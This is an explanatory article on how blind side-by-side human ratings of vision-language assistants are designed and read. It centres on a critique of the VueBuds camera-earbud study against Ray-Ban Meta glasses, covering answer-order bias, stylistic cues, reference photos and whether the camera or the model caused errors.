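# Blind side-by-side human ratings of vision-language assistants: controlling for answer order and camera quality

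## What a blind side-by-side rating measures

A vision-language assistant is an AI system that answers questions about an image in ordinary language. Some smart glasses and phones now include one. To find out which of two assistants answers better, researchers often use a blind side-by-side comparison. They show people a picture, a question about it and both assistants' answers, without saying which assistant wrote which, and ask them to judge which answer is better.

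*VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026) compared its own camera earbuds with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. On one screen, the rater sees a photograph of some paintbrushes, the question "how many brushes do you see?" and two answers, six (A) and seven (B). The rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 without being shown which device gave it. "Seven" averaged 4.5 and "six" averaged 1.7.

A gap that wide needs little interpretation, since anyone can count the brushes. Most gaps are much smaller, and interpreting them requires knowing how each answer was produced and displayed.

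### From scene to score

The ratings depend on which scenes and questions someone chooses. An assistant that counts badly will be rated lower on a test with many counting questions, and its weakness won't show up if there are none.

Then the device's own camera takes and passes on an image, called its capture, which depends on resolution, colour, glare and field of view. The earbuds took black-and-white images of 324 by 239 pixels. Software may crop the capture, compress it or stitch two views together, which can erase small print. The model, meaning only the part that turns the image and question into an answer, runs after that. People often believe they are comparing models. Chance also affects the answers, because many models answer the same question differently on a second run.

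Wording can also affect ratings when two answers have the same content. Both assistants in the earbud study correctly said that a can of sparkling water has zero calories, but one took three sentences and the other took one. A rater may prefer the shorter or longer answer regardless of the facts, or may recognise an assistant by its style, in which case the rating is no longer blind. Ratings can also be affected by position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where or when it appears.

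Raters apply different standards. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65 on a five-point scale. The share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Raters also may not see the image the model was given. For the brush question, Kim and colleagues showed raters a reference photograph, taken with a separate camera (here a phone), in place of both devices' captures. This stops raters from marking an assistant down because its picture looks poor, but camera quality could still affect the answers, since each model had already produced its answer from its own device's capture.

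Whole-number scores can hide a real difference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives an example from speech, where the judge was an AI model rather than a person. The judge gave identical scores to about 85% of pairs in which one recording had extra silence added. When it compared the two recordings directly, it preferred the one with added silence only about 7% of the time.

### Why ask people at all

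A program can check a short answer such as "seven" much more easily than a reply to "what do you see?", which has many good answers. If the program looks for a match with one stored answer, it will mark down a good description that uses different words. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a public website where visitors upload a picture, question two unnamed models about it and vote for the better reply. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, likewise calls human evaluation the most reliable approach for subjective qualities, though its cost often limits its scale.

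A vote shows only that one person liked one answer more than another, and both answers may be wrong. Of the 8,076 votes that Lu and colleagues report, 1,326 (16%) were for "both bad". A form without that option would have forced many of those voters to pick a winner.

The rater may also be unable to check whether an answer is correct. Someone who reads no Korean cannot tell a correct translation of a food label from a fluent wrong one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined this problem with text answers. Annotators gave each answer an overall score and separately marked ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each type counted towards the overall score. Refusing to answer counted most. Factual errors and inconsistency counted for less than they should.

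Adding a separate question about accuracy does not fully solve this, because the same study found that annotators struggled to judge individual criteria separately from their general impression. Asking for an overall choice first can at least keep the detailed questions from influencing it. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic voices in Indian languages, required raters to lock in their overall choice before they saw the detailed questions.

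Even so, the votes are not arbitrary. Lu and colleagues had two experts re-judge 100 of the website's comparisons, and the experts agreed with the visitors 72.5% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.59. But the experts were also giving preferences, so their agreement with visitors shows that people with and without training like roughly the same answers, not how often the preferred answer was true.

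### Choosing, scoring alone, scoring together

"Human rating" can mean any of three tasks. A rater can choose the better of two answers, score one answer without seeing the other, or score both answers side by side. The task for the brush question was to score both answers side by side, while the task on the WildVision website is to choose the better one.

A choice shows which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much unless the form asks. The International Telecommunication Union's standard for judging television pictures (ITU, 2023) covers all three tasks, and its comparison scale runs from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better"). Scores given alone show how good raters thought each answer was, and researchers can compare them with scores for other answers rated the same way, provided that raters use the scale alike. Scores given side by side look the same, but the neighbouring item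 may have influenced them. For one such method, in which one picture of each pair is an undamaged original, ITU warns that only the difference between the two scores is meaningful, and that it is wrong to describe either score with a word such as "good" or "fair".

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested how much the rating task matters, using text answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. One group of 13 crowd workers scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose between the same answers in pairs, with "equal" allowed. The researchers then turned the scores into choices by counting the higher-scored answer in each pair as the winner. The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

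The reported disagreement of about 60% overstates how much the two methods conflict, because in most of the mismatches one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, and when both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. The 40.6% agreement rate is still poor, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals of wins and ties would match about 33% of the time by chance.

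It is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the task and how much from the workers, because different workers did the scoring and the choosing. Workers on the same task also disagreed a good deal. One worker's score differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on the seven-point scale. The same caution applies to the third task, in which workers scored both answers side by side. The resulting verdicts differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons.

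People agree more when they choose between two answers than when they score each separately, which is the case for direct choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the rank correlation between a single annotator and the group ran from 0.777 to 0.923 for choices and from 0.714 to 0.870 for separate scores. The evidence against direct choice comes mostly from AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, wordy or flattering answers misled these judges more often when they chose between two answers than when they scored each alone, and that judges making a choice avoided ties even between answers of equal quality. Yet *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that AI judges gave substantially more reliable scores when they saw both answers together. It is not yet known whether people behave like these judges. ITU does not recommend any one method over the rest.

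Many papers call any single 1-to-5 question a "Likert scale". This loose use is now normal, but strictly the term refers to the psychologist Rensis Likert's method, which adds up a person's agreement with several statements. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports a count that found "Likert" scales in 82 of 147 studies of generated text.

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of the ratings that people give on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. If five raters give 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, the MOS is 17/5 = 3.4. The score is hard to interpret without the wording of the scale, because a 3 is "fair" on ITU's quality scale but "good" in the earbud study, where "fair" is a 2. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016) sets out labels for the kind of quality a score refers to and for whether it came from people or from a computer model. ITU's *Methodologies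 for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2019) warns that ratings shift with the range of quality in the test, and that people tend to avoid the ends of the scale, especially the top. It also requires a 95% confidence interval with every mean.

### Blinding, order and confounds

Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced which answer. *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* (2024), which asked people to choose between pairs of text answers, gives the usual reason, which is that raters should judge the answer and not the model's reputation. The name is easy to remove, but removing a recognisable style would mean rewriting the answer, and raters would then no longer be judging what the assistant produced.

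Answer order needs a separate control. Suppose that without any bias A would average 3.5 and B 3.6, but raters add 0.2 points to whichever answer comes first.

| Order | A's average | B's average | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first for every rater | 3.7 | 3.6 | A, by 0.1 |
| A first for half the raters, B first for the other half | 3.6 | 3.7 | B, by 0.1 |

With a fixed order, the worse answer wins, and adding a thousand raters would only make that result look more certain. Balancing the order gives each answer the position bonus half the time, so both averages are 0.1 too high but the difference between them is correct. This works only if the bonus is the same size for both answers.

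When raters choose between two answers, always showing the same one first can change which wins. Suppose a fifth of raters always pick the first answer and the rest prefer B by 60 to 40. If A always comes first, B gets 48% of the votes and loses. If the order is balanced, B gets 58% and wins, though its share is still below the 60% it would get from attentive raters alone.

Two common ways to vary answer order are randomisation, which assigns each answer's position by chance, and counterbalancing, which shows each pair equally often in both orders. The ITU recommends counterbalancing when pictures appear one after the other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a related method for several models at once, a balanced Latin square, which puts every model in each position equally often.

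Randomising the order for each rater balances it only roughly. Among 74 raters, a split of 41 to 33 is ordinary, and with a bonus of 0.2 points it would leave an error of about 0.02 points, which rarely matters. If the researchers instead toss the coin once per question and show every rater the same form, the order within that question is fixed and the full 0.2-point error remains. A reader who finds only "we randomised the order" cannot tell which method the researchers used.

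A swap test shows a judge the same pair of answers in both orders to see whether the verdict changes. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model they used as a second judge, and recorded a tie whenever its preference flipped.

Shuffling the answers does not remove a confound, which is a second difference between the compared systems that could also explain the result. A worse camera, for example, affects an assistant's answer whether that answer appears first or second. If the same assistant also has a better model, the two effects may cancel out, and no one could tell from the scores. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) covers video tests that similarly mix the effect of a device with the effect of the material it plays.

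Whether to control for camera quality depends on the question. A shopper choosing between two devices wants an end-to-end comparison, in which each model answers from the image its own device captured. Someone who wants to know which model is better needs a common-input comparison, in which both models receive the same image file.

### From choices to strengths

Choices between two systems are easy to summarise by counting wins. With twenty systems, some of which never meet, researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system i a single strength b_i and assumes that

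P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j))).

If one assistant has a strength of 1.2 and another 0.7, the difference is 0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, the stronger assistant should win 1/(1 + 0.61), or 62%, of their comparisons. Equal strengths give 50%. The predictions depend only on differences, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

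Lu and colleagues report the same model on the scale of chess ratings (Elo), which uses powers of 10 instead of exp and divides the rating difference by 400. In May 2024 their two top systems, GPT-4o and GPT-4V, were rated 1235 and 1132. That 103-point lead implies that GPT-4o should win about 64% of comparisons between the two, but it won 77%. Ties may account for some of the gap, since the researchers split them evenly between the two sides before fitting. The model also fits a single rating to each system's results against all opponents, so its prediction for a particular pair can be wrong.

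## VueBuds: camera earbuds rated against Ray-Ban Meta glasses

VueBuds are Sony wireless earbuds with a small camera added to each. The wearer asks a question aloud, each camera takes a picture, and a model on a nearby computer sends back a spoken answer. Kim and colleagues built them at the University of Washington as a research prototype and presented them in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Earbuds have small batteries and a slow wireless link, so the team used small black-and-white images. To test whether these images were good enough for everyday questions, the team had 74 people rate the earbuds' answers alongside those of Ray-Ban Meta, Meta's camera glasses. The two assistants scored almost the same, at 3.33 and 3.32 out of 5.

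The team also printed its questionnaire with all 17 pairs of answers, so readers can check much of the comparison for themselves.

### Collecting the answers

The researchers designed the 17 questions to represent what people typically ask smart glasses. All of them concern things found around a home.

| Task | Questions | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene | 4 | a novel, two trays of small items, a cluttered kitchen counter |
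| Read the text | 4 | two novels, a snack bar, a can of sparkling water |
| Translate from Korean | 3 | a bottle of soju, a packet of cream soup, a packet of cold noodles |
| Estimate the calories | 3 | a snack bar, a can of sparkling water, a can of Spam |
| Count the objects | 2 | five screws, seven paintbrushes |
| Identify a plant | 1 | a fiddle leaf fig |

The team collected one answer to each question from each assistant. A researcher pointed the glasses at the scene, asked the question aloud and transcribed the spoken reply. With the earbuds, the team captured the scene and ran the 324-by-239-pixel image through Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. The glasses had the better equipment. A University of Washington news summary describes the glasses' images as high-resolution and processed in the cloud, and Kim and colleagues expect large cloud models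 like Meta's to do better on complex reasoning.

One answer per question is a small sample of what an assistant can do. If nobody skipped a question, the 74 raters gave 2,516 scores for only 34 answers. With more raters, the study could have measured more precisely how much people dislike a wrong answer, such as "six" when there are seven brushes, but not whether the model would give that answer again on a second try.

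The answers are also at least a year old, since the lead author's dissertation, *Extending Human Capabilities with Deep Learning Powered Wearables* (Kim, 2025), already reports the same scores. Meta launched a third generation of the glasses in September 2026 (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*). Kim and colleagues do not specify which generation they tested.

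### What the raters did

The team recruited raters through personal networks and did not pay them. There were 48 men and 26 women aged 19 to 65, with an average age of 35.9. Most lived in the United States, and the others lived in South Korea, Hong Kong and Japan. Raters recruited this way may already have known what the team was building. The team also told participants the purpose of the study, but the paper does not give the wording.

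Raters first answered two questions about how often they wore ordinary glasses and how often they wore earbuds or headphones. The team used the answers to support a separate argument that earbuds could reach more people than glasses. They found that 93.3% wore earbuds and 62.7% wore glasses at least occasionally. These percentages and the team's statistical test on them are consistent only with 75 respondents, so one person may have answered these questions and skipped the ratings.

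The second part began with the instruction "Imagine you are wearing AI-enabled smart glasses." Each question then came with a picture and two answers, labelled A and B. Raters were told to score each answer independently, regardless of its length. A score of 1 ("poor") meant the answer was wrong, confusing or unhelpful, and a 2 ("fair") meant it had some relevance but left things out. A 3 ("good") meant it was reasonably accurate and helpful, a 4 ("very good") meant it was also clear, and a 5 ("excellent") meant it was highly accurate, clear and helpful.

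Asking everyone to imagine wearing glasses helped with blinding because it presented both answers as coming from the same kind of device. But raters had just answered survey questions about earbuds and glasses, so a suspicious rater might have guessed that the study compared the two. That guess would not have revealed which answer came from which device.

The instruction also asked raters to imagine being a wearer, who would hear the answer, but the raters read it instead. A listener can't skim a three-sentence answer the way a reader can. Telling raters to ignore length may have stopped some of them from rewarding an answer for looking thorough, but it also asked them to overlook something that would annoy a real wearer. The raters also didn't experience the delay before an answer, which was about three seconds on the prototype.

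### A tie that depends on the questions

Both averages are a little above "good". Kim and colleagues describe the result as "near-statistical parity" but give no margin of error for either figure. On most questions, the two assistants scored within about half a point of each other.

The earbuds' biggest win was on the packet of Korean cold noodles, where the request was "translate this for me". The VueBuds answer quoted the Korean words and translated them as "Cold Noodles". The glasses' answer described "a product labeled for a Korean cold noodle dish" and mentioned the ingredients and nutrition information. Raters gave the VueBuds answer 4.1 and the glasses' answer 2.8. Both assistants recognised the product, but only VueBuds translated the words as the user asked, which mostly explains the gap.

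The glasses' biggest win was on the paintbrush question, 4.5 to 1.7, where the earbuds gave the wrong count of six. This question has a large effect on the overall result. If the overall figures are plain averages of the 17 question scores, dropping a single question changes them as follows.

| Questions included | VueBuds | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| Without the paintbrushes | 3.43 | 3.25 |
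| Without the cold noodles | 3.28 | 3.35 |

The tie between the earbuds and the glasses depends on the questionnaire's mix of tasks. The earbuds would have come out ahead if it had included no counting questions, and could have come out well behind if it had included four or five.

The University of Washington's summary says participants preferred the earbuds' translations while the glasses were better at counting, but it generalises from only three translation questions and two counting questions. The other counting question showed five screws on a table. The earbuds answered six and the glasses answered "several". Both translations failed on the cream soup. The glasses identified it as instant noodles, and the earbuds translated the word "creams" as "Creams".

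After the ratings, the form asked people how they had decided. Kim and colleagues sorted the comments into five criteria: accuracy, directness, doing the task the user asked for, sounding like everyday conversation, and expressing the right amount of confidence. They don't report how many people mentioned each. Kim quoted some of the raters in the slides for the dissertation defense. One "really disliked when it got the count wrong", and another complained of "way too much detail". A third preferred an assistant that admits doubt to one that is "confidently wrong".

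The complaint about detail suggests that the instruction on length did not fully work. Raters could follow it exactly and still mark an answer down for rambling. The comment about confidence contrasts with the earlier research on text answers, in which refusing to answer hurt an overall score more than any other fault. When asked about the calories in a snack bar, the glasses guessed 200 to 250, while VueBuds referred the user to the nutrition label. At least one rater marked the calorie guesses down.

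### Order and recognisable wording

Kim and colleagues report that they randomised answer order to prevent position bias. They do not specify whether they drew a separate order for each rater or used one order per question for all raters.

The printed questionnaire weakly suggests that every rater saw the answers in the same order. It does not name the devices, but the paper identifies them for three of the pairs, and the wording makes the other pairs easy to sort. By that reading, the VueBuds answer comes first in ten pairs and second in seven. That split could result from randomizing the order once per question or separately for each rater. But the study used Google Forms, where giving each rater a different order would probably have required several copies of the form, and the team mentions only one. The printed version may also differ from the one that raters filled in, because it records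 age in ten-year bands, which are too coarse to produce the reported average of 35.9.

Suppose the order was the same for everyone and raters added 0.2 points to whichever answer came first. VueBuds would have gained those points in ten pairs and Ray-Ban Meta in seven, adding about 0.04 points to the earbuds' overall lead. The actual lead was 0.01, so position bias could have decided which assistant finished nominally ahead, although a gap that small has no practical meaning either way. Position bias cannot explain the two largest gaps, because the VueBuds answer comes first in both pairs, and it won one by 1.3 points and lost the other by 2.8.

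Wording is a bigger problem. Of the 17 VueBuds answers, 15 contain the word "image", usually in an opening such as "The image shows". Only two of the glasses' answers contain it, and many of the glasses' answers begin with "I see" or answer directly. The VueBuds answer is also longer in every pair. A rater who noticed these differences could recognize each assistant's answers throughout the form without knowing its name, and irritation with an early long-winded answer could have affected ratings of later ones.

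Transcription added another difference. The glasses' printed answers contain the misspellings "Salley", "controlls" and "nutrional". Since the glasses spoke their answers, these errors must have come from the person or software that transcribed them. The earbuds' answers went from the model to the page as text and contain no such errors. Proofreading would have removed this difference without changing what either assistant said.

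The phrase "The image shows" may have been avoidable too. In the examples Kim and colleagues print from their separate live test, the same earbuds typically begin their answers with "I see" or "You're holding". The two studies probably used different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each question. With the live-test prompt, the two assistants would have been harder to tell apart, and the earbuds might have scored better on sounding conversational.

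### What the phone photograph controls

For questions 1 to 15, the raters saw the phone's reference photograph, not the images captured by the earbuds or the glasses. The raters, Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's model therefore each had a different image of the same scene.

Kim and colleagues say the photograph was meant "to eliminate camera quality bias". The dissertation says more exactly that it was meant to keep participants from knowing about the differences between the cameras. The photograph therefore also protected the blinding, since a small grey picture next to one answer would have shown that the answer came from the prototype.

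Any detail lost in the earbuds' own capture was still missing from the answer. A likely example is the bottle of soju, whose label reads "Jinro Chamisul". The VueBuds answer gave the readable part as "INRO" and the name as "Chongi Sul", so at least one letter was lost somewhere between the label and the answer. Raters judged this answer against a phone photograph in which the label was presumably easy to read.

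The photograph may even have increased the camera's effect on the scores, because it was clear enough for raters to notice a misread label. They might have forgiven the same mistake if they had seen the blurry capture, since they could not have read the label either. The clear photograph is the right standard for a wearer, who sees the real bottle.

A reference photograph can also make a correct answer look wrong if it frames the scene differently. The earbuds' answer to a question about a hand holding a novel also mentioned a stove, a pot and a checkered cloth. If those things were outside the phone's picture, raters might reasonably have thought the model invented them. Kim and colleagues do not report how closely the phone's view matched those of the two devices.

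The last two questions were set up differently, but the paper and the printed form contradict each other on how. According to the paper, raters saw the phone photograph and the VueBuds capture so that they could also evaluate the earbuds' image quality. According to the form, they saw "the images from each device" because the scenes differed slightly. The form contains no question about image quality, but the scenes did differ. When the user asked what kind of plant this was, the glasses correctly named a fiddle leaf fig. The VueBuds answer described a small white dog sniffing a leafy plant, did not name the plant, and added that "the scene is in black and white."

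That remark identified the prototype to anyone who could see a colour picture of the same plant. Only one question remained, which limited the damage, though raters could have changed earlier scores if they were able to scroll back. The overall averages include both this question and the last one. Reporting the first 15 separately would have given a cleaner result.

Each model answered from its own device's capture, so this is an end-to-end comparison. This suits the team's original question, whether someone wearing cheap, low-power cameras can get answers about as good as those from a commercial product. For these 17 scenes, raters judged the answers about equally good. The result cannot show that Qwen2.5-VL is as good as Meta's model, or that camera quality makes no difference.

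The choice of scenes limits the result further. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks needed neither colour nor very high resolution. The glasses would almost certainly have won on a question such as "which of these is the red one?" The researchers also do not report whether they fixed the list of scenes before seeing any answers. If they tried scenes first and kept those that seemed suitable, they could have favoured one assistant without meaning to. They could have ruled this out by drawing questions at random from those that owners of smart glasses really ask.

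### Did the camera or the model miscount the brushes?

Kim and colleagues attribute the "six" to the model, writing that the result reveals "limitations in Qwen2.5VL's numerical accuracy". The dissertation ends the same sentence with "using images from VueBuds". This version is better supported because the study can't separate the model's effect from the camera's. The glasses had a better camera and probably a larger model, and either could explain their correct count.

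Other research shows that Qwen2.5-VL can miscount even when the picture is clear. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) tested several models on artificial images and found that most had an average relative error below 0.1 when there were fewer than ten objects. An average that low can still hide frequent mistakes. Calling seven brushes six is a relative error of 0.14, so a model that did this on half of all seven-object pictures would average only about 0.07. The study also found larger errors when objects had several colours or complicated patterns. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) also found that counts below ten were fairly accurate and that Qwen2.5-VL models tended to count too low, which fits the earbuds' answer for the brushes but not for the screws, where they counted one too many.

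A model can also take in the right information and still give the wrong number, a fault that a sharper camera would not fix. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, examined seven models layer by layer as they counted and traced the errors to the final step, which converts the model's internal representation into words. Retraining only that output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%.

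The camera is equally suspect. *VueBuds* found that Qwen2.5-VL answered more questions correctly when it received larger images from the same earbuds. *VisualDeltas* (2026) tested the 7B version on progressively smaller images. Accuracy stayed at about 67% until the images were down to 40% of their original resolution, then fell to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%. It is unknown where the earbuds' images fall in that range, because that depends on how large the original images were. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found the same model more sensitive to lost resolution than LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision or GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on one measure dropped to 8.68% at 64 by 64 pixels, but the earbuds' images have about 19 times as many pixels.

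Resolution matters for counting in particular, at least in a newer and larger model from the same family. *PhysCount* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish how many objects are in a scene from how many times those objects appear in the picture. Raising the maximum image size increased Qwen3.8-27B's score from 21.04 to 28.84, and most of the gain came before the largest size.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which asked models to count parts of familiar things that the researchers had altered. Increasing the image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on memory, tending to give an animal's usual number of legs whatever the picture showed. This is weak evidence about the brushes, because a coffee table has no usual number of brushes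 and even the study's smallest images were wider than the earbuds' captures.

A model that sometimes miscounts by one on a clear picture is likely to do so more often on a small grey one with overlapping brush handles. The model and the image quality are both plausible causes, and the published evidence does not show which mattered more here. An easy first check would have been to run the phone photograph and the earbuds' capture through Qwen2.5-VL several times each. Giving both models the images from both devices would have been a more thorough test.

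### The live test

Kim and colleagues also tested the earbuds on sixteen people, aged 20 to 44, who wore them while handling objects in a kitchen, an office and a living room. The objects included snack boxes, utensils, records and Korean packaging. Participants asked set questions, such as "what am I holding?", and requested a book's title or author or a translation from Korean. Head shape, lighting, glare and the way each person held an object could all affect the images, as in ordinary use.

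The team checked these answers against what was in front of the wearer instead of having people rate their quality. It marked object answers right or wrong and scored text reading by the share of words the assistant got wrong. For translation, it first checked whether the model had read the Korean correctly and, if so, whether the English was correct. This separates reading errors from translation errors, which the online ratings could not do.

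Over 130 trials, accuracy was 82.5% for objects, 94.3% for reading, 83.8% for translation and 86.9% overall. The overall figure matches both 113 correct trials out of 130 and the simple average of the three task scores. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they combined a word-based score with right-or-wrong ones.

These figures measure how often the earbuds were right, which the online ratings do not. They cannot show whether the glasses would have done better, because no participant wore them. The participants also knew what they were wearing, but that matters less when the score depends on a book's actual title than on someone's opinion.

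The team traced most of the errors to imaging. Fine print was too small for the sensor, bright and dark areas lost detail, and glare from metal utensils hid their shape. The lack of colour also made objects harder to recognise. None of the failures came from an object being outside the cameras' view. With Korean text, unusual lettering caused more trouble than translation.

Two trials with the same model show the problem. In one, the assistant correctly identified a book as *What's Our Problem?* by Tim Urban. In the other, asked the same question about the same book, it gave the title as "What's the Problem?" and said the author's name was not visible. The obvious difference was the image capture, though chance may have played a part.

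The live test makes the team's explanation of the brushes seem less certain. It used the same type of camera and the same model as the online study, and when the team examined the failures one by one, the camera was usually the cause. Counting may be an exception, but it was not among the three tasks, so the 130 trials did not test how well the earbuds count when someone is wearing them.

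## How much the camera changes the answer

The two assistants in the earbud study had different cameras and different models, so the study could not show which difference caused the paintbrush miscount. A simpler experiment keeps the model the same and changes only the image. Kim and colleagues ran a small one when choosing a model and an image size for the earbuds.

### Doubling the resolution

The team used the earbuds to photograph 20 scenes at two image sizes, about 160 and 320 pixels across, so the larger images had four times as many pixels. Five small open models answered questions about both versions, and people checked the answers. The questions required the models to recognise objects and scenes, read text, and translate or reason.

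With the larger images, LLaVA's overall accuracy rose by a relative 96% and MiniCPM-V's by 61%, while Qwen2.5-VL and Moondream each gained 35%. Qwen2.5-VL, which the team went on to use, reached 80.1% at the larger size, so it must have started near 59% and gained about 21 percentage points. LLaVA's accuracy almost doubled, but if it started at 20%, for example, it would have gained only 19 points.

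Text reading improved most with the larger images. Accuracy rose by 170% for Qwen2.5-VL and 84% for Moondream, bringing both to 100%. These gains imply that Qwen2.5-VL scored about 37% on the smaller images and Moondream about 54%. Moondream's large lead in reading would therefore appear only in a test that included the smaller images. With so few scenes, a handful of labels could account for that lead.

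Reading suffers first because small letters cover too few pixels. Each earbud camera spreads 324 pixels over 87 degrees from top to bottom. At 36.8 cm, which the team took as a comfortable reading distance, a letter one centimetre tall covers roughly five rows of pixels in the larger image and two or three in the smaller one. A letter three millimetres tall covers only one or two rows even in the larger image. A model may still guess a familiar product from its shape or logo, but it cannot read print that small.

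### Photographs taken by blind people

A photo can also be flawed because of how someone took it. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 photos of packaged products, such as food and medicine, from VizWiz, an existing collection of photos taken by blind and low-vision people. Of the 1,859 photos, 1,130 had at least one flaw and 729 had none. The researchers kept only photos that at least three of five crowd workers could describe, so the test leaves out the worst ones.

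The same workers had marked what was wrong with each photograph. The researchers counted blur or bad framing as present if at least two of the five reported it. The workers' reports of rotation were less reliable, so two researchers rechecked the pictures for it and counted one as rotated if both judged the product to be more than 45 degrees from its natural position.

Each model then wrote a caption for every photograph. Four researchers graded the captions without knowing which model had written them or which flaws the workers had marked. A caption passed only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "beans" failed for a can of light red kidney beans. On 200 practice captions, the graders' agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

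| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
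| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

All four models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Flaws in the photographs can also change which model does better, and that finding should outlast the scores. Molmo and Llama were almost level on clean photographs, but Llama led by eight points on flawed ones, largely because Molmo did so badly with rotation. GPT-4.1 was the best model overall, but Gemini identified more of the 75 photographs that were both blurred and rotated (50, against 43 for GPT-4.1).

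The researchers also fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each flaw separately. Blur cut the odds of a correct caption by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. Odds are the number of correct captions for each incorrect one, and a large fall in odds can be a modest fall in accuracy. GPT-4.1's fitted odds are about 38 to 1 on a clean photograph and about 4.5 to 1 on a blurred one, or 97% and 82% correct.

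Some of the drop may come from the products, since the clean and flawed photographs show different ones. A small tube of cream, for example, may be harder both to photograph and to identify. Two pictures of the same box of Mucinex, a cold medicine, avoid this problem. Both are blurred and rotated 90 degrees, but in one the frame cuts the "M" in half. All four models failed on that picture, and three of the four succeeded on the other, where the whole "M" is visible.

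### Questions asked through smart glasses

*WearVQA*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is a test set of questions about pictures taken with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Chang, Huang and colleagues at Meta had people wear the glasses in daily life and write questions with short, definite answers. They then dropped every question that all the main models answered correctly, leaving 2,520. Scores on the test set are therefore lower than a wearer could expect on ordinary questions.

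Just over half of the images have at least one of six defects. The table gives accuracy by defect for the four best of the ten models. The paper's heading labels these figures as errors, but they match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.

| Images | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 58.5% | 50.4% | 51.1% | 45.9% |
| At least one defect | 45.5% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
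| Low light | 58.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% | 43.9% |
| Cut off by the frame | 50.2% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Blurred | 46.3% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Rotated | 43.1% | 43.4% | 39.4% | 38.8% |
| Partly hidden | 41.8% | 35.2% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| Too small in the picture | 30.9% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 29.6% |

Objects that were too small in the picture caused the most trouble. Smart glasses usually have a fixed wide lens, so a price tag across the aisle covers very few pixels unless the wearer walks up to it.

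Low light apparently did not hurt GPT-4o's performance. Chang and colleagues suggest that darkness may hide background distractions. Another possible explanation is that people happened to ask easier questions about dark scenes, since each defect has its own pictures and questions.

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) avoided that problem by photographing each of 100 tabletop scenes with hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity, under bright and dim lamps. They tested 13 vision-language models along with other systems. With the scene held constant, image classifiers, which only name the object in a picture, were most accurate on well-exposed photographs and lost more accuracy when a photograph was too dark than when it was too bright. Smart glasses may avoid some of this loss if they brighten dim scenes automatically.

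Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that models could give different results for nearly identical-looking photographs taken with different camera settings. The result of a comparison with one capture per scene, like the earbud study, therefore depends on chance variation in the photograph as well as in the model's wording.

WearVQA uses GPT-4o as its grader, and GPT-4o also has the highest scores in the table. It agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of answers, but Chang and colleagues do not report whether it graded its own answers as accurately as those of other models.

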